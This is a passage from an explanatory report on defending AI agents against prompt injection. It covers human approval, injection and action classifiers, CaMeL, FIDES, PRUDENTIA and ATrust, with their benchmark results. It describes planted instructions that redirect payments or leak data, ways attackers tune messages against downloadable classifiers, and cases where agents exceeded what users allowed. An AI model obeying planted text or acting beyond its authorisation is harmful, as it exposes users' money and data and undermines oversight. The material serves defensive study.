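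Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. This group blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, setting the rules didn't make people any stricter when they were asked to approve an action.

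People seem to look harder at some decisions than others. Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan just because they want a different approach, so these rates don't measure security. They do suggest asking about a few larger decisions and making the important facts hard to miss. In the invoice example, the prompt "Pay Northfield Catering £1,840?" shows the correct name and amount, but the approver also needs to see that the account number isn't the one on file.

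Approval also has to be on. The ServiceNow attack depended on tools that ran without it.

### Classifiers that look for instructions

An injection classifier scores text for signs of planted instructions. If the score is above a threshold, the program withholds the text from the agent or stops the task. Developers like classifiers because they can add one without changing the agent, but a false alarm can make the user's whole task fail.

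In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen attack detectors. The harmless text came from two simulated environments for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without any model or attacker, so every result was harmless. One classifier, PIGuard, still gave the maximum attack score to a message saying that a password had been updated.

The table shows five of the fifteen classifiers. The first two columns give each classifier's false-alarm rate at its normal threshold. The other columns give the share of planted instructions caught when Liu set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is an older benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and programming answers. All figures are percentages.

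| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

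A developer who chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have had a poor defence for an agent like AgentDojo's. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. The main test used attacks that weren't in that data, so the score wasn't simply memorised, but the attacks appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables as the training data. Training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of attacks whose wording was in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text that resembled tool results, did best on both agent tests.

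False alarm rates varied less between the two agent tests than detection rates did. A developer can also easily measure false alarms before relying on a classifier, by running it on their own agent's ordinary tool results. Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for an agent that reads many results. If false alarms are independent, a task with 20 results has an 18% chance of at least one. If one result in 1,000 contains an attack, a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate that catches 82% of attacks will raise about twelve false alarms for every attack it catches.

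Classifiers also cost time, such as the 0.4 seconds or so per check in the SQL tests by Pedro and colleagues.

Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds, because the attacks came from fixed public collections. A real attacker who can test a message against the filter can keep revising it and send only a version that passes. The filter's average detection rate on other people's attacks is then a poor guide to her chances. All fifteen classifiers can be downloaded, some under a licence, so she could test messages on her own computer without leaving any trace in the victim's logs. A database login without write permission doesn't have this weakness, because no query she tries will gain her that permission.

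David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attack can be reworded in infinitely many ways, and he warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. A filter can still be worth having because it blocks careless attacks and forces attackers who can't test privately to experiment on the live system. David C recommends logging failed tool calls to help detect these experiments.

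### Classifiers that judge actions

A classifier can also check an agent's action before it runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, one classifier scans incoming text and adds a warning if it looks like an attack. Another reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and can block the action. This second classifier doesn't receive tool results, so text planted in them can't influence it directly. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision.

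The action classifier works in two stages to save time. A quick yes-or-no check examines every action, and slower reasoning follows only if that check flags the action. In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user had allowed. In the missed cases, the classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The agent can try another approach after a block, so a false alarm usually leads to a retry rather than ending the task.

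A harder test produced much worse results, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the research. The test used 128 requests for jobs such as deleting old branches and restarting services, worded with varying precision. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the request and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The published figures imply that 51 of its 115 misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through unchecked. Another model did most of the labelling, with some human verification. The requests were deliberately difficult, so 81% is not a typical miss rate, and neither is 17%.

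Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and attacks adapted to the newer models might succeed more often.

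Anthropic acknowledges that, with tool results hidden, the action classifier can't determine whether an agent found or made up an identifier the user never mentioned. For the forged invoice, the classifier's input would show that the user wanted to pay Northfield Catering and that the agent was about to do so, but not that the account number came from a stranger's email.

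## Tracking where text came from across the whole pipeline

The company would have caught the forged invoice by checking whether the account number came from a source it trusts. A check at a single hand-off can do this only if earlier components pass along a record of where the number came from. That record is hard to keep when text passes through a model, because anything the model has read could have affected anything it writes. Several designs deal with this by controlling what each model reads and having ordinary software keep the record.

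### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models and an ordinary program. The planning model takes the user's request, chooses the actions and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The program, called the controller, carries out the actions and moves data between the models. Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email:

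1. The planning model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. It then tells the controller to have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`.
3. The controller puts the email's text in the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
4. The planning model, which knows only that a summary now exists, tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The planning model refers to both texts by placeholder names, and neither text enters its context. If the controller pasted the summary into that context, an instruction in the email could survive summarising and reach the model that has the tools. ChatGPT's browsing failed this way when SearchGPT's answers entered the conversation history. Willison allows an answer into the planning model's context only if the controller can verify it, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

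He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single new feature that passed untrusted text to the planning model would undo the protection. It also can't stop planted text from manipulating the user. A malicious email could cause its summary to include instructions to paste a block of encoded text into some website, and that block could contain the user's private data.

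### From a request to a program

The pattern also had a flaw that Willison hadn't noticed. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, so it has to get the address from the quarantined model. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The planning model can't see the address, so it sends the document to the attacker.

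Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025 and proposed a system, CaMeL, to fix it. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. (CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, a looser use of the word than Hardy's.) Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. Bob's supposed address came from the notes, so under a policy of emailing only trusted recipients, the interpreter would ask the user before sending the email.

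The email assistant could work the same way. Suppose the user asks what the caterers quoted, and tells the assistant to send Northfield Catering a reply asking whether delivery is included. The planning model might write this program:

```
quotes  = search_mailbox("catering quotation")
summary = quarantined_llm("List each caterer's price.", quotes)
show_user(summary)
reply   = quarantined_llm("Ask Northfield if delivery is included.", quotes)
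send_email(to=contacts["Northfield"], body=reply)
```

Suppose also that the developer's policy lets an email go only to people who may read everything that went into it. Each of the three quotations has two permitted readers, the user and the caterer who sent it. The summary draws on all three, so only the user may read it, and the interpreter shows it to her. The reply also draws on all three, but Northfield isn't allowed to read its competitors' quotations, so the interpreter stops before the last line and asks the user.

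The interpreter stops even though no attack has happened and the reply may be a harmless sentence about delivery. It does so because the tags depend on what the quarantined model read, not on what it wrote. A narrower program would give the model only Northfield's message when it writes the reply. Northfield is allowed to read its own message, so the email would go out without the interpreter stopping to ask.

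Now suppose that Northfield's quotation contains a planted instruction.

| Planted instruction | Program above | Narrower program |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the whole mailbox to a stranger | No effect, because the program has no such step | No effect, for the same reason |
| Add competitors' prices to the reply | The model may comply, but the interpreter stops the email and asks the user | No effect, because the model writing the reply never saw those prices |
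| Understate Northfield's price in the summary | May work | May work |

CaMeL doesn't block the understated price because the summary goes only to the user, who is allowed to read it. It controls which actions happen and where data goes, but doesn't check whether the data is true.

The design can also improve privacy. The planning model needs to be capable but receives only the user's request, while the quarantined model can be smaller and could run on the user's computer. The company that provides the planning model would then never receive the user's email.

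### Simpler designs for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) collected a family of designs, including CaMeL, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while both agents and defences rely on current language models, so they ask what narrower agents can do safely. The designs share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

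| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a call, such as an email's wording |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misjudged |
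| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted text by reference | Change the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the deletion |

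Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Under the plan-then-execute pattern, the assistant plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the message.

Map-reduce suits tasks such as finding this month's invoices among many files and emailing them to the accounts department. One model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can do little more than be misclassified as one. This works only if the model that sends the email attaches the files without reading them.

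Context minimisation is unusual because it protects against the user's own prompt. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quotation and tell it to give a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the prompt, so the model that writes the quotation never receives the instruction about the discount.

These patterns are simpler to implement than CaMeL, since most need no interpreter or tags. A developer who knows in advance what an agent is for can often use one of them. But a fixed plan is of little use when an assistant's next step depends on what it reads.

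### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets an agent decide its next step as it goes. FIDES applies information-flow control, which researchers developed in the 1970s to track sensitive data through ordinary programs. Every piece of data carries a two-part label that records whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

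When a program or model produces something from two inputs, the output's label is the join of theirs, written with the symbol ⊔:

label(output) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2)

The join takes the more cautious value of each part. The output is untrusted if either input is untrusted. Only people who may read both inputs may read the output. FIDES treats everything in a model's context as an input.

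Suppose a quarantined model writes a reply to Northfield using the caterer's quotation and the user's own note about her budget.

| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget note | Yes | User, finance director |
| Northfield's quotation | No | User, Northfield |
| Reply written from both | No | User |

The reply is untrusted because the quotation is. Its only permitted reader is the user, since she is the only person on both lists.

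Before a tool call runs, FIDES checks whether ℓ ⊑ π, where ℓ is the data's label, π is the most restrictive label the tool's policy accepts, and ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The trusted-action policy requires that nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make the call. The developer can apply it to only some inputs, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message. The permitted-flow policy requires that every recipient is allowed to read the data.

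Sending the reply to Northfield can satisfy the trusted-action policy, because the user asked for it and the planning model never read the quotation. It fails the permitted-flow policy because Northfield isn't allowed to read the budget note. If the developer requires both policies, FIDES blocks the email. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, require only one of the two for tools that send data out. They reason that if a trusted planner decided to send something, the user presumably meant to disclose it.

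That reasoning is sound when the user asks to send a particular document, but weaker when a model that has read a stranger's text writes the message. If the quotation included a request for the customer's maximum budget, the quarantined model might add the figure to the reply, and the looser policy would allow the email. Requiring both policies would prevent this, but it would also stop the user from sending the finance director a summary of Northfield's quotation, because he isn't a permitted reader of the original message.

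Labels do solve the invoice problem, because a payment tool that requires a trusted account number would reject one copied from an email.

FIDES is also designed to keep untrusted text away from the planning model for as long as possible. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The planning model can query a quarantined model about the contents or open the variable. Opening it makes the whole context untrusted, so the trusted-action policy blocks the planning model's later calls.

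### Usefulness and attack success on AgentDojo

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as making a reservation or paying a bill, and a separate set of attackers' goals. The tester plants an instruction in data that the agent will read during an ordinary task. A program then checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's.

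Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a planted instruction written by someone who knows the agent's tools. This table gives the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack, averaged across the four settings, and the number of attacks that succeeded. "Basic" is an ordinary agent that reads everything. "Variables only" is an agent that can pass untrusted text along but never read it.

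| Agent | Policy checks | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84% | 152 |
| Basic | On | 42% | 0 |
| Variables only | On | 46% | 0 |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 0 |

The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both run with policy checks on, but its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, and the checks off, FIDES came within 6.3% of the basic agent, so much of the earlier loss came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. With the checks on, FIDES with o1 completed 16% more tasks than the basic agent.

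The zeros depend on how the data was labelled. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The experiment therefore shows that the checks work when the labels cover every route an attacker uses, but a company labelling its own data wouldn't know all those routes in advance.

The researchers also corrected the counts by hand. AgentDojo recorded 14 successful attacks on the variables-only agent with the checks on, all in the travel setting, but the researchers judged that none had really succeeded. Across the tests, AgentDojo sometimes counted an attack as successful when the policy had blocked the action or when the attack had changed only the wording of an answer.

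CaMeL seems to stop AgentDojo's attacks more reliably than it completes the tasks, although Willison quotes its developers as saying that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In tests reported in *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026), CaMeL with GPT-4o stopped every attack but completed only 34% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 71% for an unprotected agent. Zhang and Lu were promoting a rival defence, but Kolluri and colleagues also say that systems of this kind can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

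### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair to label tracking. Real agents usually ask a person before doing anything consequential. Benchmarks credit an unprotected agent with completing its tasks without accounting for those approvals, but count a task as failed if a label check blocks it. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without any approvals.

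With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks unaided. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, because the agent had to ask only when an action failed a policy check. FIDES reached 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, introduced in the same study, reached 59.1%.

PRUDENTIA's main change is to give the planning model information about the labels and policies. Without it, a planner under CaMeL or FIDES might write either of the two catering programs above, including the one that will fail the check. With it, a planner can choose the narrower program. In tests with o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73% of tasks and needed about 19 approvals for them, while FIDES completed 76% and needed about 37.

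PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text, which makes it trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user reads and endorses it once, and the agent does all ten without asking again. But if the user overlooks a planted instruction in the email, the agent will trust that too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will stop harmful actions when asked to approve them, and leave the design of the approval screen to future work. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands suggests that this assumption is optimistic.

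Another test used WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers diverted the basic agent from its task in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the tasks favored a design that hides untrusted text, because the user only asked the agent to comment on a post or upvote it, and the agent could do both without opening any untrusted text.

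### Learning what to admit

Many tasks require an agent to follow genuine instructions that it finds in web pages and messages. Such instructions are common in AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 60 longer tasks involving shopping, daily life and GitHub. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with GPT-4o in Zhang and Lu's tests.

Their own system, ATrust, gives up the guarantee to complete more tasks. It starts by trusting only the user's request. When a tool returns text, a small model splits it into segments and marks each as related or unrelated to the task, based on the request and everything admitted so far. ATrust condenses the related segments and adds them to the trusted material that guides the agent's next step. It leaves out the rest, whether malicious or merely irrelevant, so it doesn't need to recognise attacks.

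The table compares four arrangements with GPT-4o, including AuthGraph, another 2026 defence. The figures are percentages, and the tasks are ordinary ones the agent completed under attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 46.7 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| CaMeL | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
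| AuthGraph | 58.0 | 1.0 | 47.0 | 2.0 |
| ATrust | 66.8 | 1.2 | 61.1 | 4.4 |

ATrust completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, probably because planted instructions no longer diverted it. It used only 9% to 16% more tokens.

Zhang and Lu trained the small model, which has four billion parameters, on 1,030 examples. The training mattered more than size. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks on AgentDyn succeeded 3.6% of the time, but the rate rose to 35.1% when the researchers replaced the small model with the much larger Qwen3-Coder, which had no special training. Zhang and Lu take this to mean that ordinary models are vulnerable to the instructions they are supposed to screen out. Updating the trusted material also helped, since attacks succeeded 14% of the time when the small model judged everything against the original request alone.

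However, relevance is a doubtful test of trust. If a caterer asks for the other quotations to be included "for comparison", her request is closely related to the task, so ATrust might well accept it. CaMeL's tags would still show that Northfield is not allowed to read those quotations.

### A guarantee and a measured rate

CaMeL and ATrust both have low attack success rates on AgentDojo, but CaMeL's is also backed by its design. Its planning model writes the program before the system fetches the untrusted text, so no wording of that text can add a step, however many versions an attacker tries. The benchmark result alone would be weak evidence. Even with zero successes in AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.5%, and that assumes the cases are independent and typical of real attacks.

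ATrust's attack success rate depends on how the attack is worded. Zhang and Lu added one sentence before the planted instruction, claiming that the information sources that followed were all trusted and useful. Attack success on AgentDyn rose from 3.6% to 12.1%, whereas an automated method that rewrites attacks raised it only to 8.3%. Both rates are far below the 50.2% for the same agent without protection, but a determined attacker would keep looking for more effective sentences. Willison makes this point about all defences that rely on more AI, arguing that "99% is a failing grade" in application security.

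A guarantee also holds only if the labels and policies are correct and the interpreter has no bugs. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent direct flows, in which private data reaches someone who isn't allowed to read it. They don't claim that it prevents indirect flows, in which private data affects only which site an agent contacts, because preventing those would mean blocking almost every outgoing call after the agent had read anything private.

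The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the agent acted sensibly. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted her bank password changed if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions from the model but showed it the amounts and dates, which were labelled as trusted. The model classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening the descriptions. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced it.

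The choice between the two kinds of defence also depends on the model. Zhang and Lu found that attacks on an unprotected agent running on Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model, succeeded only 8.3% of the time on AgentDojo. CaMeL reduced this to zero but also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 82% to 42%. That loss of completed tasks is too large for an agent that drafts party invitations, but may be acceptable for one that can move a company's money.

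### Where tracking stops helping

Tasks are hardest when the next step depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks this way, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES, which can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, blocks the payment.

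FIDES can sometimes get around this by giving the planning model only a restricted answer, much as Jacob and colleagues did. If the user wants a reply sent to the cheapest of three caterers, the quarantined model can read the quotations and return one of three names, although a caterer can still win by quoting a false price. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list while rejecting free text.

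Labels also tend to spread. A join can only keep a label the same or make it more restrictive, so over a long session everything tends to become untrusted and readable only by the user. After reading one message from each of three caterers, an agent that keeps a single context can't write to any of them under the permitted-flow policy. Hiding text in variables delays this. Some researchers have tried to identify which parts of a context affected an answer and regenerate the answer from those parts alone, which can give it a less restrictive label.

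A developer can also relabel data. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who fooled the classifier would also bypass the policy.

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this among the system's main limitations, along with the risk that users will tire of questions and approve everything. Willison says that any design that makes users think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous", since he struggles with them himself after two decades in the field. Labels also need a source. FIDES can take an email's permitted readers from its list of recipients, but that list will be out of date if someone has since forwarded the message.

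These systems mostly can't stop false content that contains no instruction. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which FIDES would deliver as requested. A stricter policy could require every input to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't summarise email from strangers. ATrust has the same limitation. In one of Zhang and Lu's examples, a user asked an agent to transfer her remaining balance to Alice, keeping enough for the electricity bill. A filter removed the entire billing page because it contained a planted instruction, so the agent guessed that the bill was 100, when it was 156.90, and transferred too much. ATrust removed only the instruction and kept the real amount. If the attacker had altered the amount instead, ATrust would presumably have kept the false figure.

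A system also can't track text after the text leaves it. As tested, FIDES checks tool calls but assumes that answers to the user are harmless. The EchoLeak attack stole data through an image in an answer to the user, so a developer would also need to check what the browser receives. All these designs trust the user's request, but in the AgentForger attack the request came from a link. They also trust the tools, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description.

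An email normally loses its labels when it leaves the system, so the recipient's assistant has to label the text from scratch. The same happens when an agent saves a file that an unrelated program later loads, as with the cache that Cline's two jobs shared. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say the field's open problems include keeping provenance through retrieval and combining defences against prompt injection.

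### Use in products

The published results for FIDES, PRUDENTIA and ATrust come from benchmarks, not customer use. Microsoft has released code and a tutorial for FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, write that current agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Computer Use and GitHub Copilot rely on human confirmation before consequential actions. Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools without asking but asks the user before running others. Claude Code's auto mode uses a small part of the dual-model idea by hiding tool results from its action classifier, but the agent proposing the action has still read them.
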